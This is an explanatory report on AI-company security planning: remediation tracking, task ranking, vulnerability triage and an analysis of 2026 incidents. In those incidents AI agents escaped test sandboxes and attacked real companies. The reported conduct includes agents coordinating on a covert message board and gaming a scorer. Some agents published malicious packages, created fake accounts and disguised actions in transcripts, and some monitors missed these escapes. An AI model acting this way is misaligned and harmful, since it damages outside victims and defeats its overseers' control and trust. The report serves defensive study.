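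The exit criterion has to be something the team could fail to meet. Larkfield could meet "access reviewed" just by holding a meeting, so a better criterion is "no account has standing access", which fails if even one old account still has it and which anyone with the right permissions can check.

The company should also decide how to test the work before it starts. Otherwise, engineers who have spent three months on a system may be tempted to choose a test they know it will pass. The Department of Energy's *POA&M Training Reference Material* (2011) suggests that a plan state what to verify, who will verify it and what documents they need.

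CMS makes the checking stricter for serious weaknesses. A system's own security officer can close weaknesses rated low or moderate, and a risk adviser from outside the team spot-checks them. Only the adviser can close those rated high or critical. If testers hired to attack the system found the weakness, they try the attack again and then close the weakness themselves. Larkfield's outside testers would likewise repeat their attack and then close task A.

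### The federal plan of action and milestones

Larkfield's record is a longer version of one that US federal agencies have had to keep since 2001. *Guidance for Preparing and Submitting Security Plans of Action and Milestones* (Daniels, 2001), by the then director of the White House budget office, set out the format. Each agency lists its weaknesses in a table. For each weakness, the agency gives the office responsible, the money required, a completion date, the milestones and any changes to them, where the weakness was identified, and whether the work is ongoing or completed.

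Two of the rules are worth copying. Agencies may not change a task's original completion date, and must record any later date in a separate column. Suppose the head of infrastructure postpones task A from March to June and then to September. If he could overwrite the date, a manager who opened the register in August would think the task was on schedule. Under the federal rule, she would see that it was five months late and had missed two deadlines. CMS also requires staff to mark such a task as delayed and explain why.

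Under the other rule, an agency may write "completed" only when it has fully resolved the weakness and tested the fix. Otherwise the agency could report success on the day an engineer installed a new system, before anyone knew whether it worked.

Daniels also tied the plans to the budget by requiring agencies to put each project's budget identifier on its plan and state whether they would move existing money or request more. However, his sample plan for a single computer system lists six weaknesses and gives the resources required for five of them as "none", although the work includes rewriting a contractor's contract and updating a security plan. This leaves out the cost of staff time, and a manager who planned that way could give one engineer more tasks than they could finish on time.

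The agencies' quarterly updates have a different flaw. They report how many weaknesses have been fixed on time, are on schedule, are late or are new, but not how much risk remains. If Larkfield closed nine trivial findings and left R1 open, it could report that it had finished 90% of its tasks. A company that uses the format should therefore also report the remaining risk.

NIST has since included the plan in SP 800-53 as control CA-5. According to Open Security Architecture's copy, such plans are useful for any type of organisation, although only federal agencies have to report on theirs.

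### Ranking tasks instead of risks

Larkfield can now compare task A with two others. Task B patches the software on the training cluster and requires a security key at every login. It costs $600,000. The register's estimate of $400,000 left out the staff time needed to clear a backlog of old updates. Task C blocks outbound traffic by default, so machines in the cluster and in the testing firm's sandbox can connect only to approved addresses.

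The team uses its earlier estimates of expected annual loss, which were $10 million for R1, $6 million for R2 (the outsider in the cluster) and $4 million for R3. All the figures are invented:

| Task | Cost | Effect | Yearly loss avoided | Avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: end standing access | $1.5 million | R1 down 60% | $6 million | $4.00 |
| B: patch and strengthen login | $0.6 million | R2 down 80% | $4.8 million | $8.00 |
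| C: block outbound traffic | $1 million | R1 down 20%, R2 down 30%, R3 down 50% | $5.8 million | $5.80 |

Suppose the team has $1.6 million to spend. If it starts with its largest risk, it will pay for task A, avoid $6 million of expected loss a year and have $100,000 left. If it starts with the task that avoids the most loss per dollar, it can pay for both B and C and avoid about $9.2 million a year. A manager who ranked only the risks would probably also undervalue C, because C helps with all three risks but isn't the best answer to R1 or R2.

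The $9.2 million is less than the two savings in the table added together, because B and C both reduce R2. The team therefore has to recalculate after each choice:

| Tasks finished | R1 | R2 | R3 | Next dollar on A avoids | Next dollar on C avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | $4.00 | $5.80 |
| B | $10 million | $1.2 million | $4 million | $4.00 | $4.36 |
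| B and C | $8 million | $0.8 million | $2 million | $3.20 | |
| B, C and A | $3.2 million | $0.8 million | $2 million | | |

Once B has removed most of R2, C has less loss left to prevent, so its figure falls to about $4.40. C also reduces R1 by a fifth, so A's figure falls to $3.20. Together, the three tasks cut the expected annual loss from $20 million to about $6 million, a saving of about $14 million. Adding up the savings in the first table would have overstated this as $16.6 million.

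This calculation assumes that each task removes the same share of a risk whatever else the company has done, which might be wrong. If B and C stop the same intruders, C will do little to reduce R2 once B is in place, and the team should lower its estimate of C's effect again.

The order also depends on R1, the least certain of the three. Task A would rank above B if R1's expected loss were more than $20 million a year, and the team's 90% range for that loss is about $1 million to $97 million. If Larkfield counted $5 billion of damage to outsiders, as it considered doing earlier, A would avoid $44 of loss for every dollar spent and come first by a wide margin.

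### What the ratio leaves out

Some tasks don't prevent any loss by themselves, but other tasks depend on them. Listing every copy of the weights might cost $50,000 and would rank last on its own, but task A would fail if the engineers missed a copy. The team should include the cost of such work in the task that needs it. Task A also has to wait for the security keys in task B. Until Larkfield introduces them, an intruder with two stolen passwords could request access to the weights and then approve the request.

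Work that takes years is harder to fit into quarterly planning. A shielded building might not prevent any losses until 2029, so a quick fix would rank above it every quarter, and Larkfield would never start it. The company could instead decide when it will need the building, work backwards from that date, and fund the next step that it can't postpone, which this year might be a $200,000 design study.

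R4, the tampered software package, and R5, the leak of algorithmic insights, have no estimate of expected annual loss, so tasks that address them have no ratio. Larkfield could reserve a fifth of its budget for these two risks. For R4, the first task might be to trace where last year's packages came from within four weeks. Its exit criterion could be a range narrow enough to rank R4, or a decision by the head of security to treat R4 without such a range.

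Other tasks are too cheap to be worth ranking. Larkfield's lawyers should make the contract change for the testing firm's duty engineer this week.

Managers also move tasks up for reasons unrelated to the expected loss. CMS lists visibility as a factor, because a minor weakness may take priority when senior managers or outside organisations are watching it. This can be sensible if a regulator is about to visit. The team can use the ratio to show what the change would cost. If the chief executive wanted new visitor badges before security keys, the team could tell her that delaying task B by three months would add about $1.2 million to the expected loss.

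### Two rankings of AI security work

Researchers have used similar calculations to decide what the whole field should work on. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ranked 68 projects for RAND and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society scored each project's importance, and seven others scored the effort it would take. Two researchers counted how many groups were already working on each one.

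The score for cost-effectiveness is a project's average importance divided by its average effort, and then divided again by the number of existing efforts plus one. The two measures put the projects in very different orders:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights and code while they are in use | 42.7 | 0.02 |
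| Protocols for auditing AI companies' security | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier test attacks | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| A shared library of security guidance | 8.8 | 2.29 |

The library has the highest cost-effectiveness score of any project, although the experts considered it far less important than the others in the table. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the most cost-effective projects are basic tools the field still lacks. The most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or difficult technical research. Auditing does well on both measures and has the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness, but the published list of the ten most cost-effective projects leaves it out.

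A few votes could change the projects' ranking. The experts scored importance from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions the experts had worked from. Changing a score from 4 to 5 therefore added 90 points to a project's total. If all 14 experts scored a project, two such changes would raise its average by about 13 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in the importance ranking.

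Irregular also sells test attacks and security audits, and its researchers helped design the study. Gekker and colleagues disclose this and say RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

Larkfield shouldn't use the formula for its own tasks. Dividing by the number of existing efforts makes sense for a funder who doesn't want to pay for the same research twice. But thousands of other companies already use security keys, and their use doesn't make Larkfield's cluster any safer.

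*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scored areas of technical research with a simpler formula, multiplying each area's average rating for importance by its average rating for tractability, for a maximum score of 25. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

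Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow came first, with 21.25. Several of the areas closest to Larkfield's problems scored well for importance but poorly for tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.1 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 14.6 |

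These scores aren't a reason to postpone task A. The experts judged what $10 million would do for a research problem, whereas Larkfield only has to apply known methods to forty people. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes in these areas, lasting two to five years, because the experts doubted only that a small, short investment would be enough.

The survey is weak evidence for the exact order. Only three people rated the top area's importance and only four its tractability, and the experts may have favoured their own fields. But O'Brien and colleagues also published a useful separate table of the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability. Larkfield could likewise keep a second list of tasks that would avoid large losses but score badly on the ratio, and review it once a year so that nobody forgets them.

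### When findings come in thousands

A team can write a careful record for twenty tasks, but not for the 2,000 flaws that an automated scan of Larkfield's software might report in one night. AI has made such numbers more common. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of flaws, and that code written by AI may spread insecure patterns faster than people can review and repair them. Anthropic found and fixed 18,000 security issues in its own systems in 2026.

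With this many findings, security teams do triage, which means sorting them quickly by urgency. Four tools are in common use:

- **CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm that would do. The basic score doesn't measure whether anyone is likely to try.
- **EPSS**, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate is the same for every company, whether the flaw is on a weight server or in a printer.
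- **The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue**, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used. It is strong evidence of danger, but a flaw gets on the list only after somebody has exploited it.
- **SSVC**, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the team considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control they would gain, and how far essential work or public safety depends on the system. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from keeping an eye on the flaw to acting immediately.

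Three invented flaws show why Larkfield needs more than a severity score:

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS | In the catalogue | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test server with no network connection and no important data | 9.8 | 2% | No | Fix in the next regular update |
| Login page of the training cluster | 7.5 | 60% | Yes | Fix today |
| Larkfield's own software on the weight server | 8.1 | None | No | Fix this week |

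A team that sorted by CVSS would start with the test server, which matters least. The flaw on the weight server has no EPSS estimate because it is in private software and nobody has published the flaw. Larkfield's engineers also had to work out its CVSS score themselves. AI tools that search a company's own code will find many flaws like this, and a missing estimate doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is. The team has to judge the danger by what an attacker could reach through the flaw, and a decision tree makes that easier.

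The order matters because companies can't fix everything on time. CMS allows 15 days to fix a critical weakness, 30 for high, 90 for moderate and 365 for low, counted from when someone identifies the weakness, not when someone writes the plan. Suppose 200 of Larkfield's 2,000 flaws are rated high and its engineers can repair 20 a week. They would fix about 86 within 30 days and miss the deadline for the other 114. The flaw on the weight server would have a 57% chance of being fixed late if they worked in random order, but they could fix it in the first week if they sorted the flaws first.

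The team can also look for shared causes. If 600 of the flaws come from one outdated package, a single task could remove them all. CMS tells staff to record similar weaknesses in one plan, and says an organisation-wide weakness may deserve higher priority than an isolated one.

Gekker and colleagues suggest fixing urgent flaws found in test attacks within two weeks and high-priority ones within four, deadlines close to those at CMS, and then testing again. They also want companies to decide in advance which findings would lead them to redesign a system instead of adding more patches. Larkfield might choose to redesign a service after finding a third serious flaw in it within a year.

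These deadlines may be too long if attackers also use AI. Gekker and colleagues say AI is shortening the time attacks take, so an attacker may be able to find and use the same flaw within two weeks. But faster patching makes R4 worse if engineers install updates without checking them. Task B should therefore include an automatic check of where each update came from. Larkfield could let urgent fixes skip the usual waiting period, but they should still go through this check.

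## Do assessments look in the right places?

Larkfield can only set a deadline for a risk that somebody has noticed. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic learned of their agents' break-ins only after they happened. People disagree about whether the companies assessed the wrong places, were careless about a danger they already knew of, or faced a threat that no method would have listed. The answer would help Larkfield choose between extending its inventory, enforcing its existing rules and studying how its models behave, since it can't do all three this quarter.

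### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack by giving them tasks in a sandbox. It switches off some safeguards for these tests because a model that refused to hack would look less capable than it is. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could get software packages from a service inside OpenAI's research network, and many of them shared one login to it.

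OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes earlier trouble during training runs in May. An agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in the package service, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff then had several chances to step in:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
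|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | One team noticed, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the research network, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A crash of the package service, and signs that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, rebuilt it with fixes and restarted the hacking tests on July 7 |
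| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity linked to the service | They stopped the tests |

By July 8 agents were on the internet again. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained passwords and copied private code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents.

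Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many agents had tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

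OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they reasoned that the scorer would disqualify them for not getting those answers in the intended way. The agents apparently attacked a real company to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI never built.

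METR's review didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes, so the account of how staff handled the alerts comes mostly from OpenAI. The account is still unflattering, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises it as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests, and it went through 141,006 test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg that the earliest break-in dated from April.

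All three incidents happened in tests built by one outside firm. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies it as Irregular, the company that helped RAND rank AI security projects. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. In another, an internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it worked out that the accounts were real. In a third, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. This last incident was R3 (an agent escapes during outside testing)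 for Anthropic and R4 (a tampered software package) for the owners of the fifteen systems.

US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic on September 2 that it hadn't said whether it could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Nobody had noticed the break-in for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, from training as well as tests, and found no other case as serious.

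METR (2026) reported on August 31 that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Given Anthropic's experience, an initial scan is only modestly reassuring.

The Mythos 5 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was different because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. The model was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. When it failed, it tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake accounts to persuade the owner to accept it. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the attempt failed. A perfectly configured sandbox with the same permission would also have allowed the attempt. AISI has decided to run future tests offline.

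### From causes to tasks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) explains what was wrong with the company's testing and what the company changed. Several of the changes use a classifier, which here means a program that detects and blocks forbidden behaviour.

| Cause | What Anthropic did, or now asks of outside testers |
|---|---|
| It relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment | Move high-risk tests to stronger isolation; state the limits in the prompt; run a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
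| It lacked a reliable way to verify that an outside firm's sandbox was sealed | Allow no internet access by default; check this before every test; have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first |
| It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished | Monitor every run live and stop any that leaves its scope; extend later reviews to most other internal use of agents |

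A rough calculation shows that the sampling was a weak safeguard. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

Testers must now confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for another way to complete it when it doesn't. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which applies even if the connection is open. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and the connection is open, the model may treat the real internet as fake.

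Anthropic paused third-party hacking tests of unreleased models until these practices were in place. The company had been hardening its security since April, but it says this work left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

It also examined its training because it suspected models had learned to be reckless there. In April, before it knew about the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks a model could pass by cheating. Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. After the incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks and added a classifier there too.

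To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly. This is good evidence that faulty training can cause such behaviour. But the test used a higher concentration of faulty environments than ordinary training would, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause of its incidents.

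OpenAI made similar changes. It added independent layers of network controls. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had mainly covered internal coding, and it extended this to training and tests. OpenAI says the wider monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That may be optimistic. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The monitors that block actions live caught it. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already let a test continue after the June 27 alert.

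### A filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic runs classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Its August risk report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. The failure involved no misbehaving agent. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

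A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers never saw the unfiltered traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out a would-be attacker, and Anthropic thinks one could probably have been hired.

When Anthropic found the gap, it had a model read everything the contractors and staff had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people were meant to ask dangerous questions. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap caused harm, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

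Anthropic's February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so nobody tested the company's weapons classifiers there. An assessor could have confirmed that the classifiers existed and worked in the public product without learning whether they worked on the feedback platforms.

Larkfield could look for this kind of gap, without having to guess where it is, by comparing the number of requests its models answer each day with the number its classifiers examine. Anthropic's contractors averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. A difference that large between the two counts would have needed an explanation, even if everyone had forgotten the platforms existed.

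### Carelessness, missing places and model behaviour

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many security specialists would see Anthropic's error as "sloppy". He said that security companies routinely test dangerous tools in sandboxes and that their customers expect the sandboxes to work. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the break-ins negligence because neither company initially detected them itself.

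The evidence supports this view best for OpenAI. By July 5 its staff knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they didn't need a better method to learn that agents might escape. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI can fairly point out that the agents then exploited a flaw nobody had known about, but staff could have waited to restart the tests until they understood why so many agents were trying to escape.

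Some employees had apparently worried about OpenAI's security for years. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reports that five people told Reuters researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check each time. OpenAI says it reviews the security of such tools regularly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November and blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The state counts Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents, but no court has tested these allegations yet.

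Anthropic's failures look more like gaps in its inventory of places to check. The company knew that agents might escape, and since developing Mythos Preview it had used its models to search its own sandboxes for weaknesses, but it hadn't made sure that anyone did the same at the outside firm. Its checks didn't cover the contractor platforms either. In both cases, people outside the company were using Anthropic's models with safeguards switched off. Someone was careless with a setting each time, but a company that expects such mistakes needs to know where to look for them.

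Neither explanation accounts for what the models did once they were online. Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to have mistaken the internet for part of the simulation, but it had changed its view by September. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm and attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When AISI told the model that a real person was on the other side, it attacked no less often.

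An inventory of weights, code and data doesn't cover a model's tendency to attack strangers, which can vary a great deal between models. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. In a different Anthropic test, the company's newest models misused passwords or files outside their sandbox in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*.

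Still, Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been offline as intended. Keeping them offline would have prevented the harm in those four cases, even if the company didn't understand the models. Model behaviour matters most in AISI's case, because there was no isolation that could have failed.

At OpenAI, the explanations are hard to separate because the behaviour staff faced in July may have come partly from the leak they left open in May. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

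### Which methods would have listed these failures

One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". Few assessors would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves on a message board. They didn't have to, because a rule that agents must have no route to the internet covers one agent or 700. The useful test is whether a method would have led someone to check the weak point:

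| Failure | Methods most likely to have listed it | How assessors could still have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package service | A list of controls, because a login shared by many agents is hard to square with least privilege; threat modelling that treats the agent as an intruder | They might have counted the service as a protection, since it spared agents from contacting public sites directly |
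| OpenAI's staff let tests continue after alerts | STPA, which asks how an instruction to stop could come too late | They might have drawn the computers and left out the on-call staff |
| The outside firm's sandbox is open | A list of controls, under supplier security; STPA | They might have stopped at the company's own systems |
| A model treats real systems as simulated | STPA, if the analysts draw the agent as a controller that can misread its surroundings | They might have drawn it only as something that people control |
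| Contractors use a model without classifiers | An attack tree that starts from "get help with a weapon" and includes getting hired | They might not have known that contractors' traffic skipped the classifiers |

The table omits scores and dollar estimates because they rank risks that somebody has already found. In early 2026, a company that considered only events already seen, as NIST allows, might even have dropped the risk of a break-in by its own agent from its register. Capability tests would have shown that the models were becoming better hackers and needed stronger sandboxes, but not that a particular sandbox was open.

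STPA appears in three of the five rows partly because anyone who fills in such a table now knows what happened. Before the incidents, an STPA team might have spent its months on another part of the company. Similarly, Larkfield's assessors listed R3 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, so its presence in their register doesn't show that their methods would have found it in 2025.

Companies will have less excuse for leaving the risk out of future assessments. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, wrote in *Scoop* that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The sources said that severity varied, that most incidents hadn't caused any known harm, and that in some tests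 people had been trying to provoke the models.

The number is less surprising given how many tests were run. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in a test where it couldn't finish the task any other way. A million such runs would include about 15,000 attempts. Larkfield should therefore assume that its agents will try to escape in some runs, wherever they are running.

### What evidence would settle it

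The best evidence would be the companies' own risk registers from before July 2026. If Anthropic's register had an entry for outside testing firms with an overdue task beside it, the company had identified the risk but not finished the work to address it. If there was no entry, the assessment had overlooked those firms. OpenAI's register could similarly show whether anyone had listed the package service as a way out of the sandbox.

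Records of network traffic would also help. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual traffic before July 23, whether anyone had kept logs, and whose job it was to read them. If logs existed and nobody read them, that would support Martin's view. Logs can also be used to check transcripts, which agents may try to falsify. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors rely on.

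Investigators can find out how much the models' behaviour mattered by putting different models in the same faulty environment, as Anthropic has begun to do. If that environment is simulated, a model that says its targets are simulated is right, which makes the test weaker. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of the company's four incidents.

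Most public disclosures give too little detail for this kind of analysis. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 incidents in which agents caused harm their operators hadn't intended. Manifold found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them, and that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days.

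None of this would show which method finds the most risks in advance. For that, Larkfield could have two teams assess the same new system with different methods, seal both lists, and compare them a year later with what went wrong. One company probably won't have enough serious incidents to tell the methods apart, so several would have to pool their results.

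## Do the tasks get done?

Suppose Larkfield's assessors have found every serious risk and written a good task for each one. Task A, which ends researchers' standing access to the weights, has a deadline of March 31. In February the head of research asks to borrow the engineers assigned to it for three months, because a new model is late and the delay costs the company $2 million a month in sales. The team estimates that postponing task A would add about $1.5 million to the expected loss.

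The head of research has the better case on those figures. But the figures leave out the harm that stolen weights could do to outsiders, and she could make the same argument again in June. Security work that slows a company's main business is easy to postpone, because a delayed model is easier to notice than a prevented theft.

People disagree about what gets security tasks finished. Some favor public goals, because missing them embarrasses the company. Others think staff will get time for the work only if leadership orders it, and still others think companies act only when outsiders force them to. Anthropic has tried public goals and a company-wide order. Microsoft overhauled its security around the time of a damning government review.

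### Anthropic's public goals

Anthropic set the first goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in February 2026. Many of them need people from different departments, who report to different managers, to work together. Anthropic (2026) hopes that stating the goals publicly will be a "forcing function" for this cooperation. The company can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them.

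Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording and target date of each goal that the company has finished or significantly changed. A dated log on the roadmap explains the changes. Like the federal rule that preserves a task's original completion date, this lets outsiders see what has slipped. The goals stood as follows on October 19:

| Goal | Target date | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
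| Choose and start one to three long-term security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects started by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | None | Finished March 29; no new public goal followed |
| Isolated-network prototype, first phase | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30 | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical controls |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None | Counted as met by July 8; two new policy goals added in October |
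| Prototype of inference verification | September 30, 2026 | Renamed | Counted as fully met |
| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its published principles | October 1, 2026 | One rule reworded in July | Partly met; retired October 19 |
| Automated attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards | January 1, 2027 | None | Finished October 6 |
| Automated investigation of misuse | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
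| Central records of AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| A list of key security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |

Anthropic graded all of these goals itself. It also redacted parts of the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees and the board can read the full version, so they could notice a missed goal that outsiders can't see.

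Only one deadline in the table moved, which is a good record, but some goals were easier than others. Writing a report and choosing some projects probably took few people, and Anthropic had said in advance that it was highly confident of doing both. The goals that competed with other work are better evidence of whether a public date matters.

The isolated-network project was one of these. Anthropic wanted to find out, on a very small scale, how its staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase was to list what this would require and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on the general list of security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt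 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

In October, Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory, begun putting the controls into production and built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity. It hadn't focused on the physical controls, "in favor of other work". Whether the work counts as finished depends on whether it is judged by what was due at the deadline or by the full project description. The deadline applied only to the inventory and the analysis, and Anthropic went beyond both by building working prototypes. But the project as described included physical security, and the October update gives no costs or timelines. The archive marks the goal as completed on September 30.

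Inference verification checks that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, so that the company could notice if someone had secretly altered the model. Anthropic says its prototype runs on real traffic. It used to call the technique "provable inference", but decided that the name suggested too narrow an approach. A broader approach may be good engineering, but outsiders can't tell how close the prototype comes to the original goal of linking answers to weights "provably".

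The automated attacks produced the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its weapons classifiers. It wanted an internal method that could find such weaknesses at least as well as all the paid participants combined, but was only moderately confident that it would succeed. It tested its system on eight questions that the participants had also attempted, against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months.

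This result is more convincing than "broadly achieved", because the comparison could have gone against the system. But the 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate tests. The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, but the comparison covered only the biological classifiers.

Anthropic retired the goal on Claude's principles 18 days after its target date. It had been highly confident about every part of its planned behaviour tests that didn't involve studying the model's internal workings. Yet it fell short on one of those parts, because it challenged its own arguments about the model's safety less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of training data against the principles, since the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. Dropping such a check can be sensible, but the company was left with no dated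 alignment goal on its public roadmap.

Anthropic's largest security goal, still open, is to complete "a strong majority" of its list of key improvements by July 2027. This is an odd standard for a company that describes security as the strength of the weakest link. If Larkfield finished 27 of 30 improvements but not the security keys, an intruder could still log in with a stolen password.

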